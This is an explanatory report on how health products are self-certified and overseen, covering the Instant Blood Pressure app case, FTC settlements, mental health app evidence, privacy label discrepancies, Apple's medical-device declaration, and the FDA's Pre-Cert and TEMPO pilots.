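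In 2010 and 2011, USDA tested 571 samples of organic produce and found no pesticide residues in 57% of them. Another 39% had traces small enough to comply with the organic rules, and 4% had more than the rules allow. Some of the traces probably drifted over from neighbouring fields, so residues on a sample don't prove that its grower cheated.

These results are weak evidence about grain, where the biggest known frauds took place. An egg may contain no pesticide whether or not the hen ate organic corn, and the gas from aluminium phosphide largely disperses once the grain is aired. The average for fruit and vegetables could therefore look good even in a year when a large share of the animal feed sold as organic was not organic.

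## Health apps: claims that developers make about themselves in app stores

Developers of health apps write their own claims in app stores, and usually nobody outside the company has tested whether the app works. Most of the mental health apps that researchers have examined claim to be effective, but very few offer evidence. The privacy labels that developers fill in also often contradict their own privacy policies. Many of these contradictions are probably honest mistakes, which fines alone are unlikely to fix.

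### Who checks a health claim

*Smartphone Apps for Cardiovascular and Mental Health Care* (Singh, Herpertz and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of more than 350,000 health apps in Apple's and Google's stores. Each app's developer writes its description, and the store reviews the app before listing it. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* require developers to describe their apps accurately and to disclose the data and methods behind any claim to measure health accurately. Apple says there that it will reject an app if the method cannot be validated, but it doesn't promise that anyone will test the app on patients.

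The FDA regulates an app only if it counts as a medical device, which depends largely on what the developer intends it to do. An app that measures blood pressure to detect hypertension normally needs FDA authorisation before sale. Under a 2016 law, software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle is not a device, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026). Developers can therefore influence whether the FDA regulates their apps by how they describe them. The FDA has judged such software one product at a time, except in a pilot that appraised whole companies.

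The Federal Trade Commission enforces the law against deceptive advertising and expects companies to have scientific evidence for their health claims. It usually acts after an app has gone on sale, when many people may already have relied on it.

### Instant Blood Pressure

Instant Blood Pressure, an app made by the California company AuraLife, went on sale in June 2014 for up to $4.99. The user put a finger over the phone's camera, held the phone against the chest and got a blood pressure reading without a cuff. *User experience of instant blood pressure* (Plante, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2018) reports more than 148,000 downloads. The app was among the 50 most downloaded on Apple's store for 156 of its 421 days there. It left the store on 30 July 2015, for reasons that remain unclear.

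AuraLife described its blood pressure app in two incompatible ways. According to the FTC's complaint, the company's marketing claimed that the app could replace a cuff and was just as accurate. But HealthDay's *Smartphone Blood-Pressure App Often Wrong, Study Finds* reports that the company's website said the app was "for recreational use only" and was no substitute for a cuff. Apple and Google both let the app into their stores, and it stayed on sale for more than a year after the medical app website iMedicalApps published its first critical article about it (iMedicalApps, 2016).

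Doctors at Johns Hopkins University tested the app on 85 adults in August and September 2015, after it had left Apple's store. Each person sat quietly for five minutes, then took readings with the app and with a standard arm monitor, in random order. The app was wrong by an average of 12 points for systolic pressure (the higher number in a reading) and 10 points for diastolic pressure (the lower number).

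The errors were especially dangerous for people with high blood pressure, which the researchers defined as 140/90 or above. When the standard monitor gave a reading in that range, the app's reading was below the range 77.5% of the time, according to Contemporary Clinic's *Popular Blood Pressure App Unreliable for Hypertension Readings*.

The Instant Blood Pressure app asked for each user's age, sex, height and weight. Plante (2018), in *Auralife Instant Blood Pressure App in Measuring Resting Heart Rate*, reports that these four facts explained 66% of the variation in the app's systolic readings and 82% of the variation in its diastolic readings. For the standard monitor, they explained 12% of the variation in each. The app seems to have been giving people roughly the typical figure for someone of their age and build. That would explain why it missed so many high readings, since a typical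 figure would be too low for someone with high blood pressure.

AuraLife said the study's method was faulty, according to KQED's *Researchers Find Blood Pressure App Highly Inaccurate*, and suggested that the test procedure had changed people's circulation. Plante checked this against the heart rates the app had recorded in the same sessions, which a change in circulation should also have affected. They differed from the standard monitor's by less than three beats a minute on average, so the problem was with the app's blood pressure readings.

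### Why users gave it four stars

High blood pressure often causes no symptoms, so someone who gets a falsely normal reading has no obvious reason to complain. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Consumers Beware* (2018) describes a study of 261 ratings and reviews of a blood pressure app in Apple's store. The latest version of the app averaged four stars out of five. About 42% of the reviews praised its accuracy, and only 10% mentioned inaccuracy. The FTC alleged that the app's owner had given it a five-star review without revealing his connection to the company.

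People relied on the app despite the disclaimer. In 24 reviews, users said they had used it for medical purposes. Eleven of these users were managing treatment for high blood pressure, and another was monitoring their blood pressure after a heart transplant.

Plante and colleagues suspected that the app was popular partly because its mistakes were reassuring. They asked 81 people to guess their blood pressure and then use the app, and surveyed them before revealing the standard monitor's results. About half thought the app was accurate, and this share was similar whether the app's reading was above, below or close to their guess. But people whose reading was more than 10 points above their guess were less likely to say they enjoyed using the app than people whose reading was close to their guess.

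The survey was small, and the difference in enjoyment between people with unexpectedly high and unexpectedly low readings was not statistically significant, so this evidence is only suggestive. If the pattern is real, though, an app that wrongly tells people they are healthy could get better ratings than an accurate competitor and therefore sell more copies.

Instant Blood Pressure was one of several apps said to measure blood pressure. *Connected Health in Hypertension Management* describes a survey of apps for people with high blood pressure, in which 7 of the 50 Android apps supposedly worked as blood pressure monitors. No developer had validated any of these against a reliable standard. Android apps that supposedly measured blood pressure or heart rate had 2.4 million downloads and high ratings.

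### What happened to the companies

AuraLife settled with the FTC in December 2016, more than a year after the app left Apple's store. The court order imposed a judgment of $595,945 but suspended it because the company and its founder could not pay. The app's sales totalled more than $600,000, so even full payment would have done little more than take back the proceeds. A penalty close to the proceeds makes cheating unprofitable only if the authorities catch nearly everyone who does it.

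The FTC had already pursued two apps that claimed to assess the risk of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a photograph of a mole. In February 2015, the marketer of MelApp agreed to give up $17,963 and the original developer of Mole Detective agreed to give up $3,930, according to the FTC. The man who later took over marketing Mole Detective received a judgment of $58,623, but the FTC suspended that too because he could not pay. The four orders, including AuraLife's, totaled about $676,000, of which the defendants had to pay about $22,000, or 3%.

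The orders also banned the defendants from making unsupported health claims in future. The ban may have protected more people than the money did, but it does not bind other developers.

Frankfurt Kurnit's *AI Powered Detection App Gets FTC Scrutiny* describes a more recent case that ended faster. HeHealth advertised that Calmara, its app that used AI to look for sexually transmitted infections in photographs, was more than 94% accurate. The FTC asked for evidence in June, and HeHealth agreed to withdraw the app by 15 July. Some of the pictures HeHealth used to train and test the AI came from people who had never had a diagnostic test, so the company could not know whether the AI's answers about them were right. Four of the five people who wrote the company's study were its employees or paid consultants.

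### Mental health apps

*Using science to sell apps* (Larsen, Huckvale and colleagues, 2019) looked at how often developers support their claims with evidence. It analysed the descriptions of 73 high-ranking apps found by searching both major app stores for depression, anxiety, self-harm, substance use and schizophrenia.

Of these, 47 (64%) claimed to diagnose a condition or to improve symptoms, mood or people's ability to manage their own health. Only two described any direct evidence from people using the app. One cited a scientific paper, but the paper was about a questionnaire rather than the app. None mentioned certification or accreditation.

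Scientific language was much more common than evidence, appearing in 32 of the descriptions. Twenty-four of the apps named techniques, and the researchers searched the literature on them. They found good evidence for cognitive behavioural therapy for depression and anxiety, but none for "binaural beats", a type of sound that several apps offered for the same conditions. A third of the 24 apps named at least one technique for which the researchers found no evidence. The other two-thirds had not shown that they worked either, because an app can apply a proven technique badly.

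Newer research gives little reason to think that developers often have good evidence and leave it out of a short description. In early 2023, Singh and colleagues selected 48 apps for heart health and 48 for mental health, mainly journals and mood trackers. They read about each heart app and also tried it. Two heart apps and five mental health apps had evidence that they were effective. About 60% of the apps in both groups shared users' health information with other companies.

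The share of mental health apps with evidence was 10% in this study and 3% in Larsen and colleagues' study. The difference doesn't convincingly show progress, because the numbers are small and the researchers chose and assessed the apps differently.

There is less evidence on AI therapy chatbots, and they are harder to evaluate than apps with a fixed course of exercises. A chatbot can give different advice in every conversation, and its developer can replace the underlying model at any time, so a trial of last year's version may be a poor guide to this year's. An FDA advisory committee has discussed mental health products that use generative AI, but the Congressional Research Service reports that it is still unclear which count as wellness products and which as medical devices.

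Apple does at least reject some chatbots. In *Repeated Guideline 1.4.1 Rejections*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a developer complains that Apple kept rejecting an AI chat app for giving medical advice without regulatory approval, even after the developer removed wording that might imply diagnosis or therapy and added disclaimers. One complaint can't show how consistently Apple applies its rules.

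### Privacy labels

Researchers have studied privacy labels on a much larger scale than health claims, because software can compare thousands of them automatically. Developers fill in these labels themselves to summarise what data an app collects and shares. Apple introduced them in 2020 and Google in 2022. The labels cover apps of every kind, so the results are only indirect evidence about health apps, but they show how accurately developers describe their own products on a standard form.

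*PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026) and *Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun and Bello, 2026) used AI models to read apps' privacy policies and compare them with the labels on Google Play.

| Study | Apps | Evidence compared with the label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and colleagues | 7,770 popular games | Privacy policy | 53% of the games had discrepancies |
| Silva and colleagues | 1,711 other widely used apps | Privacy policy | 61% of the apps had discrepancies |
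| Silva and colleagues | Mobile games | The app's code | Labels disclosed 36.4% of the code's potential uses of sensitive data, and privacy policies disclosed 66.8% |
| Khatun and Bello | 6,051 apps of many kinds | Privacy policy | 33% of disclosures about collecting data and 31% of those about sharing it disagreed |

Khatun and Bello also found at least one discrepancy in more than 90% of apps, but that figure overstates the problem. They made 28 comparisons per app, covering the collection and sharing of 14 types of data. If the AI model misread 5% of them at random, about three-quarters of apps would show at least one false discrepancy even if every label matched its policy. When the researchers checked the model on 100 apps, roughly one in ten of the data types it reported finding in the policies was wrong. Errors at that rate could explain part of the 33% figure, but probably not most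 of it.

A discrepancy between an app's privacy label and its privacy policy doesn't show which one is wrong. Nearly two-thirds of the games in Silva and colleagues' sample shared a privacy policy with other games. A company might write one policy for ten games and mention location data because one of them uses it. The labels on the other nine could then be correct and still disagree with the policy.

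Looking at the code avoids this problem, but it can exaggerate how much data an app collects, because some of the code may never run. Watching what an app sends while someone uses it is more direct. Silva and colleagues cite an earlier study by Arkalakis and colleagues that did this for nearly 5,000 Android apps and found that 81% misrepresented their data practices on the label. This method can miss data an app sends only in situations the testers did not try, so it is more likely to understate the problem. Since all three methods found widespread errors, the weaknesses of any one method are unlikely to explain the results.

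### Lies and honest mistakes

Suppose a developer adds an advertising company's ready-made code to a game without looking at how it works. The code collects an identifier from every phone, but the developer, unaware of this, writes on the label that the game collects no data, so the label is false although nobody has lied. Mattel was in a similar position when it sold toys without knowing what was in its contractors' paint.

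Several studies that Silva and colleagues review suggest that developers often report their apps' data practices inaccurately. Surveys found that developers misunderstood Apple's privacy labels. Khedkar and colleagues found that Android developers frequently struggled to report their data collection accurately, partly because Google's definitions were abstract and no automated tool showed developers everything their apps collected.

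Khandelwal and colleagues compared more than 100,000 apps available in both Apple's and Google's stores and found that the privacy disclosures differed for 60% of them. A developer trying to hide something would have good reason to give both stores the same answers, so many of these differences look more like confusion than deception. Some may be legitimate, because the two stores ask different questions and the two versions of an app may work differently.

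Dishonesty probably explains some of the errors too. Most of the discrepancies that Khatun and Bello found were omissions from the label, and a developer who wants to attract customers would prefer a short list. But a developer who doesn't know what the code collects will also leave things out, so none of these studies can show what share of false labels are deliberate.

Developers who make honest mistakes need help as well as fines. If the stores scanned each app's code and showed the developer what the label seemed to be missing, honest developers could correct their mistakes before anyone downloaded the app, and dishonest ones would find it harder to claim they didn't know the label was incomplete.

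### Apple's medical-device declaration

Since March 2026, developers of new health apps have had to declare to Apple whether their app is a regulated medical device, and the App Store shows the answer to customers. The rule covers apps sold in the United States, Britain and the European Economic Area if they are in a health or medical category or frequently include medical information. Developers of existing apps have until early 2027 to answer, according to MacRumors' *Apple Requires App Developers to Declare Regulated Medical Device Status*. After that, they cannot update their apps until they do.

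A developer who answers yes must supply a statement of what the app is for, safety information and a link to the instructions. Apple also asks for a registration number in the United States and the EU, but not in Britain. A developer who answers no only has to click "Save". Apple's *Declare regulated medical device status* does not describe any step where Apple checks the answers against official registers, and says that for apps already live, the information appears on the store within 24 hours.

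Apple also accepts claims from developers who have certified their own apps under European or British medical device rules, so the App Store may show claims that nobody outside the developer's company has checked.

The declaration could still be useful. A doctor or competitor can look up a registration number, and a developer who invents one leaves evidence of the lie. A false "no" is harder to detect because it comes with no number to look up. The declaration may also help customers tell medical apps from wellness apps. Mason Hayes & Curran's *MDCG Guidance for Medical Device Software Apps Available Through Online Platforms* says EU guidance had recommended that app stores make this distinction clearer.

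Apple's review rules probably offer more protection against another Instant Blood Pressure. They now ban apps that claim to measure blood pressure using only the phone's own sensors, which iClarified lists among later additions to the guidelines. A reviewer can enforce this ban by reading the app's description, without running a clinical study. Under the guidelines, labelling an app "for entertainment purposes" also does not excuse inaccurate device data, so AuraLife's disclaimer would probably not help it today.

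Some developers respond to these rules by looking for a description of their app that is less likely to trigger them. In *App Rejected for Diabetes Risk Assessment*, another post on Apple's forum, a developer says Apple asked for approval from health authorities in every country where the app would be available, and asks whether there is a recommended way to present it as a wellness or educational app instead.

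### The FDA's 2026 policy on wellness products

The FDA has recently made it easier to sell some blood pressure products as wellness products. In July 2025, it sent WHOOP, which makes wearable fitness trackers, a warning letter about a blood pressure feature, according to Blank Rome's *FDA Loosens the Reins on Wearable Tech*. That September, the FDA's *Do Not Use Unauthorized Devices for Measuring Blood Pressure* (2025) told consumers not to use unauthorised blood pressure features on smartwatches and rings. The agency said these products did not qualify for its wellness policy because they were neither low-risk nor intended solely for wellness.

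Less than four months later, the FDA changed its position. Its *General Wellness* (2026), issued on 6 January without a formal comment period, allows companies to sell some of these products without FDA authorisation. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains the conditions. A wristband could report blood pressure along with sleep and pulse rate if it doesn't pierce the skin and its maker sells it only for wellness. The maker must not mention a disease, offer guidance on treatment or claim that the wristband can replace an FDA-cleared device. It may suggest seeing a health professional if a reading falls outside a certain range, but it can't call the reading abnormal.

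The blood pressure values also have to be validated. This is the most important safeguard, but the FDA does not check the validation before the product goes on sale. For wristbands like this one, the agency has in effect replaced its own review with the maker's claim that the values were validated.

Instant Blood Pressure would have broken the new rules, because its readings were wrong and its maker, AuraLife, claimed it could replace a cuff. A company that avoids such claims could still do harm if its validation is poor. People with high blood pressure are likely to look at the number on their wrist whatever the company says it is for, just as some of AuraLife's customers ignored the disclaimer.

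The guidance does not directly address AI, but Covington suggests it might help companies argue that AI tools that analyse data from wellness wearables are not medical devices either.

Covington also points out that a company may have to validate its readings but can't advertise them as clinically accurate. A company that has paid for a careful study will therefore find it hard to tell customers how its wristband differs from a competitor's barely tested one. Akerlof described a similar problem in the market for used cars, but here the regulator's own rules make it harder for honest sellers to stand out.

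## The FDA's pilot of certifying software companies instead of products

Between 2017 and 2022, the FDA explored certifying the companies that make medical software, so it could review their products more lightly or not at all. The agency itself appraised the companies, and every product in the pilot still went through ordinary review, so this was not self-certification. The FDA concluded that appraising a company could not generally replace checking whether each product works and is secure. It published no evidence on whether companies that do well in an appraisal make safer products.

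### Why the FDA wanted to judge companies

The American system for regulating medical devices, which dates from 1976, puts them into three classes by risk, and the FDA reviews the riskier ones before sale. This suits a hip implant, which may stay the same for years. But a software company may update an app every month, so by December most people may have stopped using the version reviewed in January. If the company has to wait for a new review before making an important change, it may also put off fixing a fault.

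The pilot's final report, FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), gives three premises for judging the company instead:

1. Careful and consistent development produces safe software.
2. Some of what a company tells the FDA about one product, such as how it tests changes to its code, is equally true of its other products.
3. Checking that a company keeps to good practices, and keeps improving them, can work better than reading about them again in every application.

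The second premise is hardly controversial. The first is less certain, because a company can carefully build software around a mistaken medical idea.

### How precertification would have worked

A company would first have gone through an "excellence appraisal" based on five principles:

- Patient safety, including how the company manages risks.
- Product quality, including how it measures quality and deals with defects.
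- Clinical responsibility, including what part its medical staff play.
- Cybersecurity responsibility, including how it looks for threats and responds to them.
- A proactive culture, which means doing more than basic staff training and collecting reliable data on quality.

*Assessing the Food and Drug Administration's Risk-Based Framework for Software Precertification* (Alon, Stern and Torous, 2020) describes two levels of certification for companies that met all five of the FDA's excellence principles. A Level One company could sell low-risk software without review and would get a shortened review for its other products. A Level Two company, which also had a history of making safe and effective health products, could sell both low-risk and moderate-risk software without review.

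The risk of each product depended on how serious the patient's condition was and what the software did about it. The FDA took the categories from an international forum of device regulators, which numbers them from I (lowest risk) to IV:

| Patient's condition | Software informs care | Software guides care | Software treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not serious | I | I | II |
| Serious | I | II | III |
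| Critical | II | III | IV |

A meditation app that claims to relieve anxiety, for example, would fall in category II because it would count as treating a non-serious condition. A Level One company would need a shortened review before selling it, while a Level Two company could sell it without review.

The developer would determine the category itself, so this part of the plan did resemble self-certification. A developer would have had an obvious reason to describe its app as guiding care instead of treating a disease.

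Once the software was on sale, the company would track how well it performed in real use, and the FDA would monitor the results. This was supposed to make up for the lighter review beforehand.

### The nine participants

The FDA chose nine companies from 103 applicants, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists. Apple, Fitbit and Samsung were best known for consumer electronics. Johnson & Johnson and Roche were large healthcare companies, and Verily was Google's sister company for health research. The other three were much smaller: Pear Therapeutics, which made apps for treating addiction; Phosphorus, a genetics company; and Tidepool, a non-profit that makes diabetes software.

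The FDA chose nine companies for the pilot so that it could start without approval from the White House budget office. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires a federal agency to get that approval before it puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies.

The pilot later ran into trouble because few companies took part and all of them were volunteers. The FDA could not make them hand over anything the law did not already require. They did supply a lot of extra information, but each measured its work differently, and the agency struggled to combine the results into a repeatable method.

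### What the tests found

The FDA first tried the idea on applications it had already decided. Its staff looked at whether a summary of a company appraisal could replace some of the usual documents about the software. They found that a brief statement that the company was precertified could work if reviewers did not have to examine the appraisal themselves, and a detailed report could work if they did. Summaries of intermediate length "prompted more questions than they answered", especially among reviewers who had not seen an appraisal firsthand.

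A one-line certificate raises few questions partly because it gives no details to question, so the lack of questions is less encouraging than it seems. American buyers of soybeans falsely sold as organic also had genuine certificates.

The second set of tests was meant to use new products, which volunteer companies would submit through De Novo, the FDA's pathway for new kinds of low- and moderate-risk devices. The agency would then compare its ordinary review with a "mock" package that combined an appraisal of the company with a shortened review. Only the ordinary review would determine the FDA's decision, so patients' safety would not depend on the experiment.

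The pilot had few suitable products because only nine companies took part and most medical software does not need the De Novo pathway. There was also a legal problem, because when the FDA approves a De Novo application, it creates a new category of device, with requirements that apply to similar products from any company. Special rules written for a company in the pilot would therefore have applied to competitors the FDA had never appraised.

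The FDA decided that De Novo was not the best way to test its plan. The final report omits how many products the agency compared and how often the mock package and the ordinary review led to the same decision. The rate of agreement would have been the most direct evidence on whether precertification could work.

### Appraisals without a fixed standard

The FDA began the appraisals without set criteria because it did not want to commit to a design too early. Its staff talked to engineers, medical staff, customer service teams and human resources departments, in person or remotely. This was a reasonable way to explore an unfamiliar industry, but the results were not specific enough to support regulatory decisions. The FDA concluded that any future programme would have to define in advance what it was looking for. American crash tests do this with fixed pass marks.

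The FDA learned more from a company's data on its own performance than from its written procedures alone. The agency distinguished three levels of maturity. At the lowest, a company could show that its staff followed its procedures. At the next, it could identify the measurements it used to keep its products safe. At the highest, it could point to specific occasions when those measurements had led it to improve something. The third is the most convincing, because it would be harder for a company to invent a history of changes than to write an impressive manual.

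FDA staff collected about 250 possible indicators from the companies, a public workshop, written comments and published research. They sorted them into nine groups:

1. Complaints.
2. Data quality.
3. Defects.
4. How many customers activate and use the product.
5. Regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something else.
6. Releases of new versions.
7. Rollbacks, when a company withdraws a faulty update and restores the old version.
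8. Services, such as how much of the time the software is available.
9. Security.

Many of the 250 overlapped because companies used different names and formulas for much the same thing. Some of the formulas would also make poor tests. The report's "deployment failure rate", for example, is the number of releases that failed within 30 days. Suppose one company releases 60 updates in a month and three fail, while another releases two and both fail. The first company scores worse, although 95% of its releases worked and none of the second company's did.

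Other indicators depend on how hard anyone looks for problems. A company can lower its confirmed defects per thousand lines of code by fixing its software, but also by testing less or writing longer code. Complaints per unit sold would have been a poor measure of the Instant Blood Pressure app's accuracy, because most users did not know its readings were wrong. If good scores brought lighter review, companies would have more reason to improve their scores in whatever way was easiest.

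### What a company's record can and cannot replace

The FDA's main finding was that appraising an organisation would not replace product-specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. Such reviews were particularly valuable for products that were new or carried higher risks. The main finding undercut the plan to let Level Two companies sell moderate-risk software with no review. The agency also said it needed to do more work to identify even low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough.

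Good engineering doesn't guarantee that a medical app's readings are accurate. The maker of Instant Blood Pressure could have had excellent engineers who tested every update and fixed every crash, and the app could have worked exactly as they designed it, but its readings would still have been wrong. Only a comparison with a reliable monitor could have revealed the error. Cybersecurity also depends partly on the product, since an app that controls an insulin pump offers an attacker very different opportunities than a symptom diary does.

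Even when a company's record predicts quality, it gives only the probability that a given product is safe. Suppose 98% of products from certified companies are safe, compared with 90% from other companies (both figures are invented). Certification would then be very informative about companies in general, but a certified company with 50 products would still sell one unsafe product on average, and the certificate would not help anyone find it. Randy Constant's organic certificate had a similar weakness, since it applied to his farm and not to the grain he sold.

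A company can also change after its appraisal. Google completed its purchase of Fitbit in January 2021, midway through the pilot. New owners may improve or worsen a company's practices, and an appraisal from before the sale would be poor evidence of whether they had got better or worse.

Still, checking the company has a big advantage when software changes constantly. Regulators learn little about next month's update from reviewing one version. A company with good automated tests and a quick way to withdraw a bad release is better placed to handle all its updates. The same trade-off arises with AI developers' safety frameworks, which also describe how a company intends to work.

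The FDA preferred to combine appraisals of companies with reviews of products. A thorough appraisal would cover the practices that a company's products share, and reviewers would spend their time on clinical evidence, cybersecurity and whatever else was particular to each product. This seems sensible, although it would save companies less time than the original plan. The report also suggests that the FDA could leave appraisals to third parties it had accredited. If companies chose and paid these appraisers, they would have the same conflict of interest as organic certifiers.

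The FDA decided it could not practically run the programme under existing law. *Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program*, its page recording the end of the pilot, concludes that a new approach to such technologies would require a change in the law.

### Sorting 120 real apps

While the pilot was still running, Alon and colleagues tested the plan's risk categories on apps that people were using. On 20 June 2019, they took the top ten apps from both Apple's and Google's stores for each of six conditions, 120 apps in total. The conditions were addiction, anxiety, depression, diabetes, high blood pressure and schizophrenia. Two researchers tried each app with made-up user profiles, put it in a risk category and recorded 24 features, such as whether it had a privacy policy. They settled disagreements by discussion.

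Of the apps, 95 were judged to deal with conditions that were not serious, 7 with serious conditions and 18 with critical ones, which were all schizophrenia. Because so many apps dealt with conditions that were not serious, the result usually depended on whether the app treated or diagnosed a condition or only helped to monitor it.

In the main comparison, 58 apps needed no review and 62 needed at least some. (The article's figures for individual conditions add up to 64 and 56, possibly because six apps gave no health advice.) The FDA would have reviewed fewer than 62, because that count includes category II apps, which a Level Two company could sell without review.

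| Feature | Apps exempt from review | Apps that might need review |
|---|---|---|
| Offered an intervention, such as a therapy exercise | 8 of 58 | 35 of 62 |
| Offered health information | 25 of 58 | 45 of 62 |
| Used data from another device, such as a smartwatch | 15 of 58 | 5 of 62 |
| Explained whether users could delete their data | 37 of 58 | 34 of 62 |

Alon and colleagues thought the first result was promising, because bad treatment can do more harm than a bad diary. But the categories are partly defined by whether an app offers treatment, so the difference is unsurprising. The researchers also had trouble telling treatment from monitoring. People with mental health problems sometimes feel better just from recording their symptoms, so a mood diary might be both. A mindfulness app could help one user relax and be part of another's treatment for severe depression.

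The results for physical illnesses are more worrying. All 20 diabetes apps and 15 of the 20 blood pressure apps were exempt, although both conditions can kill. An app that took blood pressure readings might have counted as monitoring a condition that was not serious, and a certified company could then have sold it without review. The FDA might have classified these conditions differently, but since careful researchers could read its draft this way, developers probably could have too.

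The researchers also criticised the framework for exempting apps that raised privacy concerns. This objection is weaker, since the risk categories measure medical risk and the company appraisal was supposed to deal with security. The study does show that the categories needed clearer definitions. But because the sample was small and the researchers did not test whether any of the apps worked, it does not show how many dangerous apps the categories would have let through.

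### Objections from both sides

In October 2018, Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith asked the FDA whether it had the legal power to run the programme, how it would monitor products after sale and whether it had the capacity to. They supported updating the rules for digital devices but said that changes had to comply with existing law and "not compromise public safety" (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren, Murray, Smith Press FDA on Oversight of Digital Health Devices*, 2018).

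The FDA's public answer to the legal question was its 2019 plan to use the existing De Novo pathway. It also sent the senators a detailed reply that June, but they wrote again in October, repeating their doubts about safety and legal authority (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Senators Warren, Murray, and Smith Raise Further Questions About the FDA’s Oversight*, 2019). Three years later, the final report largely confirmed the legal objection. On safety, the FDA could fairly answer that the pilot put nobody at extra risk, because every product still had an ordinary review. The senators were more concerned about the permanent programme that might follow.

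Theodore Lee of Yale University and Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital warned in *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Precertification Pilot Program for Digital Health Software* (2018) that precertification might give developers less reason to study whether their software was safe and effective. Healio's *Experts express concerns about FDA precertification program for health apps* (2018) reports that they also feared less rigorous oversight, with uncertain results for patients.

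The concern about incentives is a strong one. A clinical study costs money and may produce an embarrassing result, so a company that can sell its app without one may well skip it. The FDA was counting on data from real use to fill the gap. Such data can quickly reveal crashes and complaints, but they are much worse at showing whether patients would have done just as well without the app. In its final report, the FDA accepted much of Lee and Kesselheim's point by keeping clinical performance among the things reviewers should examine for each product.

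Some people in the industry worried instead about too much regulation. Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in “FDA Readies Digital Health Pre-Cert Program”*, described the deal as "faster approvals for more FDA authority". He noted that the agency had said for years that it did not intend to regulate low-risk software, but the draft programme covered medical software of every risk level.

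### What happened to the participants

The later history of the nine companies is a rough test of whether a good reputation predicts safe products. It tests only reputation, because the FDA never precertified any of them. The FDA also chose them partly for variety, so selection did not mean it had found them excellent.

Fitbit has the most awkward record of the pilot's participants. In March 2022, while the pilot was still running, it recalled its Ionic smartwatch because the battery could overheat and burn people. Fitbit had sold about a million of the watches in the United States, where 78 people had reported burns. In January 2025, it agreed to pay a $12.25 million civil penalty over the Consumer Product Safety Commission's charge that it had failed to report the danger immediately. The penalty was about $12 per watch sold in the United States, whereas Fitbit had offered each owner a $299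 refund.

An appraisal of Fitbit's software would probably not have revealed a bad battery. The late reporting is more relevant because it concerns how a company responds when customers report injuries. A good appraisal of "patient safety" or "proactive culture" should detect such a weakness, but the FDA published no results for individual companies, so outsiders cannot tell whether Fitbit's did.

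The FDA selected Samsung for the pilot in 2017, a year after the company recalled about 1.9 million Galaxy Note 7 phones in the United States because their batteries could catch fire. Pear Therapeutics, also in the pilot, filed for bankruptcy in April 2023, which exposed another weakness in the plan. A programme that relies on companies to monitor their products for years needs some arrangement for when a company no longer exists.

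These cases cannot show that reputation is worthless, because large companies sell so many products that a recall at some point is likely even if they are careful. If each product had a 2% chance of a recall, a company with 50 products would have a 64% chance of at least one. The pilot's nine volunteers were far too few for a proper test, which would appraise many companies, keep the scores secret from the people who investigate faults, and then compare the rate of serious problems per product at high-scoring and low-scoring companies.

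### TEMPO: selling first and collecting evidence later

The FDA started another experiment in December 2025. Its *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025) invited manufacturers to offer certain devices to patients before the agency had authorised them for that use. The devices must be for use in ACCESS, a trial payment scheme in Medicare, the public health insurance mainly for people over 65. ACCESS pays for managing chronic diseases, and the payments depend on whether patients' health improves.

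The FDA does this through "enforcement discretion", which means telling a company that it does not intend to enforce certain rules. A company can ask it to set aside three main kinds:

- The requirement for FDA authorisation before sale.
- The rules for devices that are still under investigation.
- The federal rules on informed consent and review by an ethics board in clinical research.

The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) points out that the second kind of rule often requires little of digital products anyway. Where those rules do apply, relaxing them mainly helps a company by letting it charge for a device it is still studying.

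In return, the FDA expects companies to collect data on how patients fare, share it during the pilot and later apply for ordinary authorisation. Applicants should supply evidence that the device is adequately safe and could reasonably be expected to help, along with information about their quality system and a plan for reducing risks. They should also propose performance goals, a statistical analysis plan, a date for the later application and regular reports, perhaps every six months, on injuries, new risks and progress.

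Under TEMPO, the FDA therefore looks at the product as well as the company, and excludes devices that could pose a serious risk to patients. TEMPO could also be much bigger than Pre-Cert, with up to about ten manufacturers in each of four areas of medicine. The FDA's notice relies on information requests that the budget office had already approved, which may be how the agency avoided the nine-company limit this time.

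The FDA named the first participant, the glucose sensor maker Dexcom, on 22 July 2026. Dexcom's programme combines health data with AI-generated advice. The company intends it to help screen people for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes, and it may also help people with prediabetes control their blood sugar (FDA, 2026). FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the devices in the pilot are effective for these uses.

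Three more companies had joined by 21 August, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot* in Becker's Behavioral Health. Cadence has a tool that helps clinicians adjust blood pressure medication, and SonderMind has an app for adults with depression or anxiety. Limbic has an AI voice agent that provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone, overseen by a clinician. MedTech Dive describes Limbic as based in London, although the FDA had said it would choose US-based manufacturers so that it could inspect them more easily. Limbic may qualify through an American subsidiary.

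Patients must give "enhanced consent" before a provider uses one of these devices. According to Hogan Lovells, another law firm, this means the provider must tell them that the device is in an FDA pilot and that the agency will receive some of their data. A patient told this might not realise that the FDA has not yet checked whether the device works for its intended purpose.

The quality of the evidence will depend heavily on what the companies compare their patients with. Suppose a clinic enrols people whose blood pressure averages 150 on the day it measures them. Some of them were having an unusually bad day, and the group's usual average might be 145. A month later, the group would seem to have improved by five points even if the device had done nothing. The FDA asks for a statistical plan, but its notice does not require a comparison group. Without one, a company could honestly collect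 data from thousands of patients and still not know whether its product had helped them.

ACCESS does put some pressure on providers. Medicare can remove those that fail to meet its standards, and it plans to publish providers' risk-adjusted patient results. The FDA appears to have less leverage over when manufacturers seek authorisation, because each proposes its own date. A company with disappointing data would have little reason to hurry unless the FDA was willing to resume enforcing the rules while patients were using the device.

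## Studies that measured cheating by certified firms and their inspectors

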